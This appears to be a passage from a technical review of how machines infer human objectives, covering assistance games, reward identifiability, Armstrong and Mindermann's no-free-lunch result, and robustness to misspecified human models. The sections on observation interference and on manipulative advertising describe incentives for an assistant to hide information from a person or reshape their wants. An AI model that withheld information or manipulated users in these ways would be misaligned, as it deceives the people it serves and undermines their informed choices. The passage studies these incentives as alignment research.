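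Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people for the machine to train with. Those that only maximised reward predicted real people's actions poorly and built much too fast. Others were trained to imitate five people recorded over 18 building sessions. The person built alone in half the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the rest. These imitation models predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated. After ten minutes, the most accurate of them had finished 41% of the house, compared with 80% for real people. A method called piKL added planning, searching for rewarding actions while staying close to what an imitation model would do. The version trained on all the recordings finished 75% of the house and predicted people's actions almost as well as the imitation models, so Laidlaw and colleagues chose it.

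This approach doesn't require assuming a number of levels of teaching, because the machine learns a good response to one fixed simulated person. If the people in the recordings did any teaching, the simulated person can imitate it.

Sixteen people then tested AssistanceZero. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a machine trained to imitate a human assistant, and with an expert human player. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating machine's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. In simulation, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179.

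Participants were especially impressed by how the machine learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Nobody had programmed this rule. The network had learned to predict the person's goal from their actions, and a person who wanted a taller wall would have had no reason to break those blocks.

The test shows that the method can work with real people on a large problem, though the setting helped. The test houses were new to the machine but came from the same collection as the training houses, so it had a good prior. The imitating machine is also a fairly weak baseline, since its final training used only the recorded sessions with the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their method with training on human ratings, the usual approach for chatbots, because ratings were hard to apply to single moves in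 the game.

### Goals that nobody listed

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. Messages would be the actions, and a written task description would be the hidden objective. One language model would play the person, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed the task. They expect such a chatbot to ask more clarifying questions. It would also gain less from only appearing to succeed, because the judge is given the task description and the simulated person's approval earns no reward. They have not built this system, and its success would depend on how well a language model can imitate someone who wants something and explains it badly.

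*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) defines *open-universe assistance games*, where no list of possible goals exists beforehand. In its method, GOOD, a language model reads the latest exchange with the person and proposes new goals, including ones the person only implied. It also drops goals that the person has achieved or probably no longer holds. In one version, the language model ranks the remaining goals by comparing two sets of them and judging which is more likely given the conversation. The machine then acts on the most likely set.

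Here the language model's judgement replaces the Boltzmann formula. To estimate which goals are more likely, the model must still account somewhat for what people with other goals would have said, but it has no explicit choice set or β for a designer to check.

### When the machine hides information

In all the games defined above, both players see the state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, let each player see only part of it and ask whether a machine that fully shares the person's objective would ever keep information from them. An action *interferes with observations* if it leaves the person with less information than another available action that has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They prove that the best policy sometimes requires such an action.

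One reason a machine might hide something from a person is to send a signal. If it can't speak but knows that the oven is faulty, it could cover the kitchen thermometer to warn a person who understands what that means. Emmons and colleagues show that this can happen even when the person plays optimally. There is always another optimal solution in which the machine's policy as a whole doesn't interfere with what the person observes, but it may rely on conventions that people would find unnatural.

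A machine can also hide information to learn what a person prefers. A shopper who sees the prices may buy the cheapest peanuts, and the machine learns nothing about their taste. If the machine covers the prices, it learns from the shopper's choice which peanuts they like. The incentive to hide information disappears if the person can tell the machine their preferences directly, or if they choose optimally, taking the machine's learning into account.

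The most troubling incentive, to hide information from the person, comes from the Boltzmann model. Suppose a person chooses between two trains, and the express saves 10 minutes on half of all days and 1 minute on the rest. If each minute is worth 1 and β = 1, the model predicts that a person who knows only the average saving of 5.5 minutes takes the express 99.6% of the time and saves 5.48 minutes on average. A person who sees the exact saving each day takes the slower train on 27% of the days when the difference is 1 minute, and saves only 5.37 minutes on average. A machine that relies on this model would hide the timetable to increase the person's average saving. If the person doesn't make such mistakes, the machine has withheld useful information without any benefit.

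Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the machine's policy will be less certain about the world, but not systematically wrong. But few people know the policy of a machine they use, and someone who takes a covered thermometer at face value won't realise that it was a warning. In Emmons and colleagues' experiments, machines with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere, and doing so destroyed information the person could have used.

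## Which objectives can no amount of observation tell apart?

A machine can learn more about what someone wants by watching them for longer, but some objectives lead to exactly the same behaviour, so even an endless record of that behaviour gives no reason to prefer one of them to another. An objective is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Suppose the machine already knows the person's whole policy. Further observation then can't reduce any uncertainty that remains about their objective. How much remains depends on what the machine knows about how the person decides.

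### Constants and scale

Suppose first that the person is exactly Boltzmann-rational and the machine knows it. Adding the same number to every option's value then leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, as with the walker's two paths. So does doubling every value and halving β, because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore fixes the amount of noise at 1 and measures all rewards in that unit.

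This is mostly harmless, because neither change affects which option the person prefers. But the scale matters when a machine serves several people. A careless chooser with strong preferences leaves the same record as a careful chooser with weak ones, so the machine can't tell from their choices whom to help first.

### Rewards that cancel out

When choices come one after another, there is a less obvious way to change the objective without changing behaviour. Ng and colleagues described it in 1999 as *potential-based reward shaping*. Pick any function Φ, called a *potential*, that gives each state s a number, and replace the reward R with

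$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. In effect, the person collects Φ on reaching a place and pays it back on leaving. Along any route these payments cancel, except for the one at the starting point, which is the same for every route. All the action-values in a state s therefore fall by the same amount, Φ(s), and the person's choices depend only on the differences between them.

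For example, suppose a person decides every hour whether to spend the next hour at home or in the park. Under objective A, an hour in the park is worth 1 and an hour at home is worth 0. The discount factor is 0.5. Setting Φ to 0 at home and −4 in the park turns objective A into objective B:

| Where the person is | What they choose | Reward, A | Reward, B | Action-value, A | Action-value, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
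| Home | Home | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Home | Park | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Park | Park | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Park | Home | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Under B, the person dislikes going to the park and gets the biggest reward for leaving it. But under both objectives, the action-value of choosing the park is exactly 1 higher than that of the alternative, wherever the person is. With β = 1, a person with either objective therefore chooses the park 73% of the time.

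Now suppose the park introduces a two-hour limit, so anyone who stays for a second hour has to go home after it. A person in the park will be at home an hour later whatever they choose, so only the immediate reward matters. Staying is worth 1 more than leaving under A and 1 less under B. The person therefore stays 73% of the time under A and 27% under B, even though no record of choices in the old park could tell the two objectives apart.

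For Boltzmann-rational people, shaping accounts for all of the remaining ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents a theorem that goes back to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. If β, γ and the transition probabilities are fixed, two objectives lead to the same policy if and only if they differ by a potential in this way. Some ambiguity is unavoidable because the policy contains fewer numbers than the objective. In the park example, the policy consists of two numbers, the chance of choosing the park from each place, while the objective consists of four.

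### What economists do about it

Economists met the same problem in *dynamic discrete choice* models, which they use to infer preferences from decisions made over time. A well-known 1987 study, for example, looked at when to replace bus engines. In these models, the person always picks the best option, but which option is best depends partly on temporary circumstances that the economist can't see, such as a friend waiting at the park gate. If those circumstances have a suitable distribution, the choices follow the Boltzmann formula.

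Kang proves that this model gives the same probabilities as a common model in machine learning, in which the person is rewarded for keeping their choices somewhat random. So we can't tell from a record of behaviour whether the person spent those 27% of hours at home at random or for good reasons that nobody wrote down. This matters for a machine meant to help the person, which might smooth out random variation but should respect the reasons.

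Every such family includes an objective that requires no insight into the person. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that one can always set the reward of an action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. In the park example, these rewards would be −0.31 for the park and −1.31 for home. This objective fits the behaviour perfectly, and a person who had it would need no foresight, because every future would look equally good to them. A machine that adopted it would have learned little more than one that copies behaviour.

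To choose between the objectives in a family, economists usually assume that they know the reward of one *anchor action* in each state. In the bus study, the anchor was replacing the engine, which has a known price. Kang shows how everything else follows. The ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference between two action-values. The anchor then fixes their level, because the value V of each state has to satisfy

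$$V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a_s] - \log \pi(a_s \mid s)$$

where a<sub>s</sub> is the anchor action in state s, and π(a<sub>s</sub> | s) is how often the person takes it. (V here allows for the unseen circumstances, so it differs slightly from the values in the table, though the behaviour is the same.)

If the machine assumes that an hour at home is worth 0, then V(home) = 0.5 × V(home) + 1.31, or about 2.63, and V(park) is the same. Choosing home therefore has an action-value of 0.5 × 2.63, or 1.31, and choosing the park has an action-value of 2.31. Subtracting the discounted future value, 1.31, from the park's action-value leaves a reward of 1 for an hour in the park, so the machine has recovered objective A.

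It would also have recovered A if the person's real objective were B, since both produce the same behaviour. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair while the park stays as it is, but once the time limit is introduced, a wrong anchor leads to a wrong prediction. An anchor is most believable when independent evidence supports it, such as the price of an engine. Rawat and Rust give another plausible case, a study of people reading serialised fiction in which the researchers anchored the value of stopping at zero.

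### Which predictions survive

Some predictions don't need an anchor because they are the same for every objective in the family. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the machine can compare the value of any two policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. In the park example, always choosing the park is better than always choosing home by 2 under both A and B, whether the person starts at home or in the park. The machine can also predict what the person will do if an option disappears, such as when a streaming service drops a programme.

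The predictions that fail are about changes in where actions lead, like the park's time limit, or in how much the person discounts the future. In Rawat and Rust's example, a self-driving car whose developers inferred a reward function from city driving may drive badly in the countryside, where traffic behaves differently.

Observing the person in more than one environment helps a lot. Watching the park for a few days under its new rule would distinguish A from B. Rawat and Rust report a theorem by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to identify the objective up to a constant if their transition probabilities differ sufficiently. This supports Larian and colleagues' proposal to collect evidence in several environments, though it still assumes that the person has the same objective in all of them.

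Economists have made good predictions despite these limits. Rawat and Rust cite two field experiments in which a model fitted only to the control group accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour. So the necessary assumptions can be close enough to the truth, at least in well-studied areas.

### Beliefs and patience

So far, the machine has also been given the person's beliefs and their discount factor, which measures how much they care about the future. If it has to infer these too, the ambiguity gets much worse. Someone who never goes to the park may dislike it, or may wrongly believe that it is always closed. Choices can also carry no information about patience. Under objective A, the person can reach either place from the other at any time, so they choose the park 73% of the time whatever their discount factor.

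Rawat and Rust explain that objectives, beliefs and discount factors can't be recovered together without further assumptions. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and often take the discount factor as given. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the environment, also assume rational expectations, though less visibly.

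Researchers can also infer beliefs from a known objective. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game. They could then infer what servers believed about their chances with different serves, and they attributed the servers' mistakes to distorted beliefs. Without the assumption about winning, the same serves could have come from players with accurate beliefs who wanted something else.

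### Even a known objective may not be enough

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks how well an observer who sees an agent's rewards as well as its choices could predict what the agent will do in a new setting. The paper is written with AI systems in mind, but its mathematics covers any agent that picks the action it believes is best. It also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action leads to in the familiar setting.

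One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, X and Y, and knows how each affects patients' blood pressure and recovery.

Suppose doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the original patients had. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that both fit everything anyone has observed. In one, treatment X works for 80% of the new patients and treatment Y for 20%. In the other, X works for 40% and Y for 80%. Nobody can tell from the AI's past choices and results which model it relies on, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose.

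The observer can rule out a treatment only if another would do better even in the worst case. Among the original patients, 40% had the relevant blood pressure and recovered with X, while 20% had it and recovered with Y. The other 60% of patients had a different blood pressure, so their results don't show how they would respond under the second drug. If X worked for none of them and Y for all of them, X would help 40% of patients and Y 80%. If X worked for all of them and Y for none, X would help everyone and Y only 20%, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

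The range narrows if the new setting was already common in the old data, or if the observer has seen the agent in several settings. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that something has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. The range also widens if the agent pursues something that merely correlates with the recorded rewards. Without an assumption about how the two are related, the observer can infer nothing from past behaviour about what the agent will do in the new setting.

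### When the way of deciding is unknown

All of these results assume that the person or agent pursues its objective competently, apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split a person into an objective R and a *planner* p, the process, with all its biases, that turns the objective into behaviour. The machine knows the policy π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations they have never met, and looks for a pair that produces it:

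$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose someone eats chocolate every evening. At least three pairs fit:

| The person | Objective | Planner | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves chocolate and plans well | Eating it is worth 1, not eating it 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward | Buy more |
| Hates chocolate and plans perversely | Eating it is worth −1, not eating it 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Throw it away |
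| Wants nothing | Everything is worth 0 | Eats chocolate whatever the objective | Anything |

A more sensible explanation might be that the person likes chocolate, also wants to lose weight, and gives in when tired. A machine that inferred this might suggest keeping less chocolate in the house. The behaviour fits this explanation exactly as well as the other three.

Armstrong and Mindermann extend the three simple explanations to everything the person does, and call these *degenerate* pairs. In the first, the objective gives 1 to whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Under this pair, the person never makes a mistake, so if they trip on the stairs, they wanted to trip. The second reverses the signs of both the objective and the planner. In the third, the planner ignores the objective and always returns the same policy.

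The third pair also gives a one-line proof of their first theorem. For any policy, there is a planner that returns that policy whatever the objective is, so any objective is compatible with it. A machine that knows nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out any objective by observing behaviour. Results like this are called *no-free-lunch theorems*, because they show that learning is impossible without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann see theirs as a case of David Hume's principle that no statement about what ought to be follows only from statements about what is.

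In terms of Bayes' rule, the machine needs the likelihood

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and can't calculate it without a prior P(p) over planners. The Boltzmann model supplies one by putting all the probability on a single kind of planner.

### The sign flip

The lover and the hater of chocolate are an example of a general symmetry. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every objective as if its sign were reversed, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

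$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Every explanation of a person's choices has an opposite that fits equally well, in which everything good for the person is bad and they tend to choose what is bad for them. In the Boltzmann formula, reversing the signs of both β and R leaves their product unchanged, so the predicted choices are the same. The formula excludes the opposite explanation only because researchers require β to be positive. That requirement is very reasonable, but no observation of the person's choices supports it.

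Reversing the sign of an objective also shows how badly a machine could do. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that for every policy the machine might follow, there is an objective under which its regret is at least half of the greatest regret possible. To prove this, let V<sub>R</sub> be the value of the machine's policy under the objective R, and let max V<sub>R</sub> and min V<sub>R</sub> be the values of the best and worst policies. The machine's regret is max V<sub>R</sub> − V<sub>R</sub> under R, and V<sub>R</sub> − min V<sub>R</sub> under −R. These add up to max V<sub>R</sub> − min V<sub>R</sub>, which is the regret of the worst policy under either objective, so at least one of them is at least half of that.

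Suppose either that buying chocolate is worth 1 and throwing it away is worth −1, or the reverse. A machine that always buys it risks a regret of 2, the greatest possible. A machine that flips a coin has an expected regret of 1 in either case, and the theorem shows that no policy can guarantee less. Behaviour alone can't rule out this worst case, though a real machine wouldn't necessarily do this badly.

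*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such explanations with two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory because they only need the predictions. But a machine that serves a person has to act on that person's objective, so it matters which explanation is right. Someone who loves chocolate and someone who hates it need opposite things from the machine.

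The problem also arises when a machine can influence people. Suppose it shows someone manipulative advertisements and they buy the product. The advertisements may have made the person want the product, so that buying it is rational, or they may have overridden the person's judgement without changing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations fit the person's behaviour before and after the advertisements. A machine that gives the first explanation even a small probability may have an incentive to manipulate the person into wanting something very easy to supply.

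### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The idea that a person hates chocolate and perversely eats it every evening sounds absurd, and the obvious way to avoid such explanations is to prefer simpler ones, a principle known as *Occam's razor*. This works well in other problems. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists sensibly start with the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. In the usual version, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's prior probability.

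They first show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest explanations possible. Take any pair that fits the behaviour. Applying its planner to its objective gives the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But a program for the policy also needs only a short addition to become a program for a degenerate pair. For the person who wants nothing, it is enough to turn the policy into a planner that ignores its input, and to add an objective that is zero everywhere. If K stands for complexity and c for the length of these additions, then

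$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\text{simplest pair that fits}) + c$$

The mirror image of the sensible pair is also about as simple as the sensible pair, because it only takes two changes of sign.

The other half of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably *more* complex than the degenerate ones. They give three reasons for it. One is that a full account of someone's biases is very detailed. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

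People also disagree about what counts as rational, so choosing one account of rationality takes information that isn't in the behaviour. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In a classic puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years and haven't found one.

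Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. The results still hold if it also counts a program's running time, although two of the three pairs then need a slightly different definition of a planner. Penalising only complex objectives favours the person who wants nothing, and penalising only complex planners favours the person who always does exactly what they want. Requiring the planner and the objective to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows mixtures of them, such as a person who wants nothing in half of all situations and does exactly what they want in the other half.

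### How strong is the argument?

The no-free-lunch theorem and the sign flip are beyond dispute, but the conjecture is much less certain. The evidence for it mostly shows that people find it hard to *state* a theory of their own biases. Such a theory might still add little length to a program that already reproduces everything they do. A brain presumably produces behaviour using something like wants, beliefs and shortcuts, and the shortest program for the behaviour may well do the same. Describing the sensible pair would then take little more code than describing the policy, and that pair could even be the simplest of all.

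In that case, the constant c would matter a great deal. If the degenerate pairs were only 20 bits longer than the sensible one, they would start out about a million times less probable. Occam's razor might therefore still favour the sensible pair, even though the pairs are of comparable complexity.

Even so, the machine would have to read an objective off the program. Programmers can write the same procedure as maximising a score or minimising its negative. A program that steers towards low values of some quantity could describe a person who dislikes that quantity and plans well, or one who likes it but plans in a way that reduces it. Both descriptions fit the same code, so the code's length can't decide between them. The program also has no label marking where the objective ends and the planner begins, so the evening craving for chocolate could be part of what the person wants or a flaw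 in how they pursue it.

The result also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. They restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no settled definition. But the dependence on language doesn't do much to rescue Occam's razor, because anyone who picked a language that makes the sensible pair short for that reason would already have decided which pair is sensible.

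People infer each other's objectives all the time. They can usually tell when someone is angry, and they agree that being drunk makes people worse at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this objection by arguing that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. For example, the undergraduates who ranked candy choices for Jern and colleagues agreed closely on what the choices showed, but only because they all assumed that people try to get the candy they like.

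### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call these shared assumptions *normative*, because they concern which objectives are likely and what counts as deciding well. They conclude that a machine can't infer what people want without some of them. This is less discouraging than it sounds. The Boltzmann model assumes too much, since people's mistakes aren't just random noise, and simplicity assumes too little. There is a lot of room between the two, and they hope that a few modest assumptions plus enough data would do the rest. (Several methods that try this come up in the section on learning how a person decides.)

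They illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Both objectives lead her to call, even though they are exact opposites.

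In a companion post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong considers whether Alice's behaviour in other situations would reveal her motive. Friends could watch how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. Armstrong agrees that this would convince anyone, but only because people already have firm ideas about how someone in love behaves. In theory, an agent could love Bob and still act in every situation exactly like someone who wants his money, though it wouldn't be recognisably human.

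Armstrong therefore proposes that the machine take its normative assumptions from the way people model one another, and describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". An advantage is that the machine could apply these assumptions to everyone, whereas it could infer little about one person from what another wants. Armstrong also thinks the ways people interpret each other partly define human values. This raises the question of whether there is a fact about values to find, which is left for a later section.

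One commenter on the post objects that this only moves the problem. People interpret each other through a process in their heads, and we can't identify that process from behaviour any better than we can identify what they want. The interpretations can also be wrong. If someone thinks a friend wants one thing but would conclude on reflection that the friend wants another, a machine that copied the first impression would serve the friend badly.

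Armstrong concedes that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting the preferences, but doesn't think either task is hopeless. The theorem is only about behaviour, so it wouldn't apply to a machine that could look inside the person. In the poker example, one version of Alice might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, while the other might estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is *below* one half. Both procedures lead to the same call, but an observer who could read them could tell the two Alices apart. Similarly, people imagine situations and label some outcomes as better than others, and Armstrong suggests looking for those labels in the brain.

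This also requires assuming that the parts of the procedure mean what they appear to mean. It needs much better neuroscience too, and Armstrong admits that this part of the plan is close to science fiction for now. The commenter adds that a brain also models other people's likes and dislikes, so the machine would have to work out which labels belong to the person it is meant to serve. Despite these doubts, the commenter considers this the most promising approach to learning values so far.

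## How wrong is the inferred objective when the model of the person is wrong?

If a machine's model of the person is wrong, the machine can become confident of the wrong objective. When the problem is only that several objectives fit the same behaviour, it can stay unsure which one is right.

Suppose Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes one tedious day, which has a utility of -1 for her, and finishing a day later makes almost no difference. She puts it off for eight days and writes it on the ninth. Most people would conclude that Alice cares about the paper and procrastinates. But after six days, a machine that models her as optimal apart from random noise will assign a very high probability to her not caring about it.

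Suppose the paper is worth either 10 or nothing to Alice, the machine initially considers these equally likely, and β = 3. If the paper is worth 10, writing it tomorrow is almost as good as writing it today, so a Boltzmann-rational Alice waits each day with probability 0.5. If it is worth nothing, writing it takes effort for no benefit, and she waits with probability 0.953. Six days of waiting therefore have a likelihood of 0.016 if she cares and 0.75 if she doesn't, and the probability that she cares falls to 0.02. When she finally writes the paper, that probability rises only to 0.11. If the machine also has to infer β, it then concludes that Alice acts largely at random, and its estimate of the paper's value to her returns to about where it started.

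The machine's model leaves out *hyperbolic discounting*, a well-documented tendency to care much more about today than about tomorrow, but almost equally about two consecutive days in the distant future. A common formula divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd. Suppose k = 4 and the reward for the paper arrives two days after Alice finishes it. Writing it today is then worth −1 + 10/9, or 0.11, to her, and writing it tomorrow is worth −1/5 + 10/13, or 0.57. Every day she prefers to write it tomorrow, until the ninth, when she can no longer put it off and 0.11 is still better than nothing. This Alice waits with probability 0.80 even though she cares, so a machine that models her correctly still gives "she cares" a probability of 0.26 after six days. A machine that thinks she is equally likely to be a discounter or an optimal planner gives it 0.15.

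### Good predictions can hide wrong values

A machine can infer the wrong objective and still predict most of a person's choices, so its prediction errors don't always reveal the mistake. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would bring it below 99%. A machine that picks the model with the best predictions would then pick the wrong one. The mistake becomes obvious only when a shortcut to the goal appears and the person takes it.

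Better explanations don't always predict more accurately. Linguists have good reasons to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built around trees predicted text worse than models that treated it as a plain sequence of words. The details of how people work may well reveal their goals, since people who study for an exam don't study like people who enjoy the subject, but the model that best predicts those details may still have the goal wrong.

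*Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (Steinhardt, 2018) describes the general problem. Fitting a correct model to enough choices recovers the person's objective, but if the model is wrong, the fitted "objective" is whatever value best predicts the choices. For example, people may prefer cold drinks on warm days, but a shop's records don't include the temperature. A model fitted to those records may attribute the preference to something else that happened to vary with the weather, or treat it as noise.

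More data doesn't fix this. Steinhardt compares it to fitting a straight line to a curve. With a million points, the line's slope is very precise, but it depends on which part of the curve the points came from, and the line predicts badly elsewhere. Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions across many different situations, including ones that call for an intervention. One commenter objects that a sufficiently capable machine would try other kinds of model by itself, just as anyone would give up on a straight line after seeing the curve. Trying other models would work in the drinks example if someone records the temperature, but it wouldn't help with objectives that predict the same choices everywhere, such as those of the chocolate lover and the perverse chocolate hater.

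### When small errors stay small

No model of a person will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right objective. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that this depends on what one assumes about the person.

They describe the objective by a list of numbers θ, and the machine picks the θ̃ that makes the recorded choices most probable. They measure the error in the model by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the person's real policy π* and the assumed policy π̃:

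$$D(\pi^* \,\|\, \pĩ) = \sum_a \pi^*(a)\, \log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pĩ(a)}$$

This is zero if the model gives every action its correct probability, and it grows as the model gives low probabilities to actions the person actually takes.

Their negative result is that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small divergence can lead to a squared error of more than half the largest possible. In their example, a person sets a dial somewhere between 0 and 1 and likes settings near θ best. Suppose θ is almost 0, and the person chooses exactly as the machine expects except in a tiny interval around 1, where their choices are a billion times denser than it expects. The interval can be so narrow that the person hardly ever chooses a setting in it, so the machine's model is almost perfect. But if the one recorded choice falls there, the machine infers that θ is about 1.

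Hong and colleagues don't expect this to happen much in practice. The proof places the person's bias at exactly the actions the machine observes, and it would be strange for a person to pick 1 but almost never pick 0.999.

Their positive result rules out such people by assuming *strong log-concavity*. For any action, if we plot the logarithm of its probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. They also assume that a single θ fits the data best. Under these assumptions,

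$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\, D\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)$$

With unlimited data, the machine chooses the θ̃ that fits best. Because the loss has curvature of at least c, the true θ* must fit worse than θ̃ by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. But it can fit worse by at most the divergence, which is how far θ*'s predictions are from a perfect fit. So the squared distance is at most 2/c times the divergence.

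The usefulness of this bound depends on c. Take a choice between two options whose values differ by θ, with β = 1. The bend is then p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better option. If θ can be as large as 2, c is about 0.1 and the multiplier 2/c is about 19. If θ can be as large as 5, the multiplier is about 300. The bound is weakest for people who choose reliably, because they can behave almost identically even when their strengths of preference are quite different.

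The bound on the divergence itself can also be very loose. For a person who misjudges where actions lead, Hong and colleagues bound it by 2|A|R<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in the transition probabilities, where |A| is the number of actions and R<sub>max</sub> the largest reward. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, that factor is 80,000, so an error of 0.001 in the person's beliefs allows a divergence of up to 80.

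Log-concavity can fail in ordinary problems too. Hong and colleagues give a 3 × 3 grid where going up from the centre is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of going up then has two peaks as θ varies, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Their experiments were more encouraging than these constants. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a goal of unknown value or stop at a closer one worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some of these people underestimated that risk, and others discounted the future too heavily. The machine modelled all of them as noisily optimal. Its error about the goal's value grew at most in proportion to the divergence. The same was true in the game Lunar Lander, where the machine inferred the position of a landing pad from the flights of simulated pilots who misjudged their engines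 or were still learning.

Ten real people also played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the ten, treated this policy as the true model of a person, and gave the machine a series of human models that mixed it with a near-optimal policy. The closer the mixture came to the imitated policy, the more accurately the machine located the pad.

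This test was fairly easy for the machine, which had to infer only one number and was given successive models that moved directly towards the true one. Psychologists usually discover biases one at a time, and two biases may partly cancel, so a model that accounts for only one could do worse than a model that ignores both. Even when a better model lowers the upper bound on the error, the error itself may not fall. Milli and Dragan proved, for example, that a model can predict a teacher's behaviour better than another model does and still infer objectives less accurately.

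### Which mistakes a model tolerates

A different approach is to ask which people a given model can safely be applied to. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) call a model robust to a certain kind of person if a machine that uses it, given unlimited data, always infers an objective equivalent to the true one. Two objectives are equivalent by their weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and by their stricter standard if they rank all policies in the same order.

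If the model recovers objectives up to that standard for the people it describes, it also does so for someone else exactly when that person behaves as the model would predict for someone with an equivalent objective. For example, the model still recovers an equivalent objective for someone who acts as if all their preferences were twice as strong as they are, because doubling an objective doesn't change how it ranks policies.

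*Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), a plain-language summary, reports that the assumption of perfect optimality is very fragile and that the Boltzmann model tolerates at least moderate errors. The *maximal causal entropy* model, in which the person gets a bonus for keeping their choices random, falls between the two. Such a person might prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections, because the faster route goes wrong if they make a mistake.

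A machine using the Boltzmann model will still get the optimal policy right when a person's mistakes follow a pattern that the formula gets wrong, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. The machine will misjudge how much worse the other actions are, but it will still infer that the most common action is the best one. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because on each of the first eight days her most likely action is the wrong one.

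A wrong β is also harmless here, because it only changes the scale of the inferred values. It mattered for the walker in the mud because that machine compared two objectives with fixed values.

But none of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how wrong the inferred objective can then be. To compare two objectives, Skalse and Abate remove from each whatever doesn't affect how it ranks policies, scale what is left to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. This measure is 0 for objectives that rank policies identically and 1 for objectives that rank them in opposite orders. They prove that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to a value of at least 0.5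 between the inferred objective and the true one.

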